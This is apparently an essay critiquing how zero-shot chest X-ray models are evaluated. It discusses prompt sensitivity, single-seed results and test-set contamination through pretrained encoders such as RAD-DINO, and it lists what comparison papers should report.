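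Rewording the text given to a model can change its score. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* kept the model, images and labels fixed and changed only the phrases that described tuberculosis. On one dataset, the AUC of the model CheXficient ranged from 0.622 to 0.835. A developer who tries many phrases for a new model but only one for the baseline gives the new model an advantage.

Yoon and colleagues qualify CARZero's higher score on CheXpert by noting that the test set has only 500 cases. This caveat is fair and would apply equally if SentZero had scored higher. Their own experiments illustrate the problem, since versions of SentZero with different components scored between 0.898 and 0.916 on CheXpert, and the full model's 0.904 was not the highest score. All versions used the same single seed, so the scores don't show how much of that range is due to chance.

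### Checking whether a model trained on the test data

Developers can unintentionally test a model on images that were used to train it. Many start from an encoder that someone else trained on several public datasets. SentZero, for example, uses RAD-DINO, an encoder that Microsoft trained on X-rays without using labels or reports.

Yoon and colleagues report checking that RAD-DINO's training data excluded their test images. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO*, which lists 136,787 PadChest images in the training data of the public version. PadChest has 160,868 images, so Microsoft left out about 24,000. Even if all of those were among SentZero's 39,053 test images, RAD-DINO would still have trained on about 15,000 of the test images. The version in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024), the paper that introduced RAD-DINO,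 used 160,817 PadChest images, nearly all of them. Yoon and colleagues could be right only if they used some other version.

SentZero's AUC on PadChest is 0.861, ahead of the 0.853 of GLINT, the next best model in Yoon and colleagues' table. But a stripped-down SentZero, without any of the components they introduced, already scored 0.859. Most of the lead therefore comes from something the two versions share, and the encoder, RAD-DINO, is an obvious candidate. RAD-DINO may be a good encoder, or it may benefit from having been trained on PadChest images.

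RAD-DINO was trained without the labels, so it could not have memorised them. It could still have learned what X-rays from Alicante look like, which would give it an advantage over a model trained only on images from other hospitals. Microsoft publishes the list of training images, so researchers can rescore SentZero on the test images that are not on the list and check whether it still leads.

The RAD-DINO encoder appears not to have been trained on CheXpert's test images. Its model card lists 223,648 CheXpert images in the training data, exactly the total of CheXpert's training and validation sets. Because the encoder was trained on the validation images, they are less suitable for comparing models built on it with other models.

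RadZero uses an encoder that Stanford AIMI released in *CheXpert Plus* along with the reports. Its CheXpert score therefore measures performance at a hospital whose X-rays the encoder had already learned from, whereas the only chest X-rays CheXzero learned from were from Boston. *CheXpert Plus* has 64,725 patients, 185 more than CheXpert's original training set, so some come from outside that set. They may all be from the validation set, but anyone who trains on the new release should check its patient IDs against the test set.

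Training on a test hospital's reports is a more serious problem than training on its images, especially for PadChest, where training on a test image's report is almost the same as training on its label.

Some developers take care to keep test images out of their training data. *CheXWorld* (2025) states that its training data excluded the validation and test images of CheXpert and the NIH collection. Dong and colleagues removed patients and studies that appeared in both their PadChest training data and PadChest-GR test data. A competitor's model could still have been trained on those test images if it was built on an encoder such as CXformer, which M42 Health says was trained on all available PadChest images.

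### What a paper should report

Another researcher can check a comparison between two models if the paper gives:

- the test images, the views used, the number of patients, and the number of positives for each finding
- who set the labels, whether from images or reports, and how the authors matched different names for findings
- each finding's score, and an interval for the difference between the models that comes from resampling patients
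- the number of panels under which each model leads, if the readers' separate answers are available
- the number of training runs, the spread of their scores, and everything the authors chose on validation data
- for each baseline, whether the authors ran it or copied its score, with the image size and text they used
- every dataset that any part of each model learned from, including a borrowed encoder, and the images left out.

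A paper comparing models should also include a file with each model's score for every test image, listed by the dataset's image names. Anyone with access to the labels could then run a paired test, compare the models on other findings, or remove images used to train one of the models.
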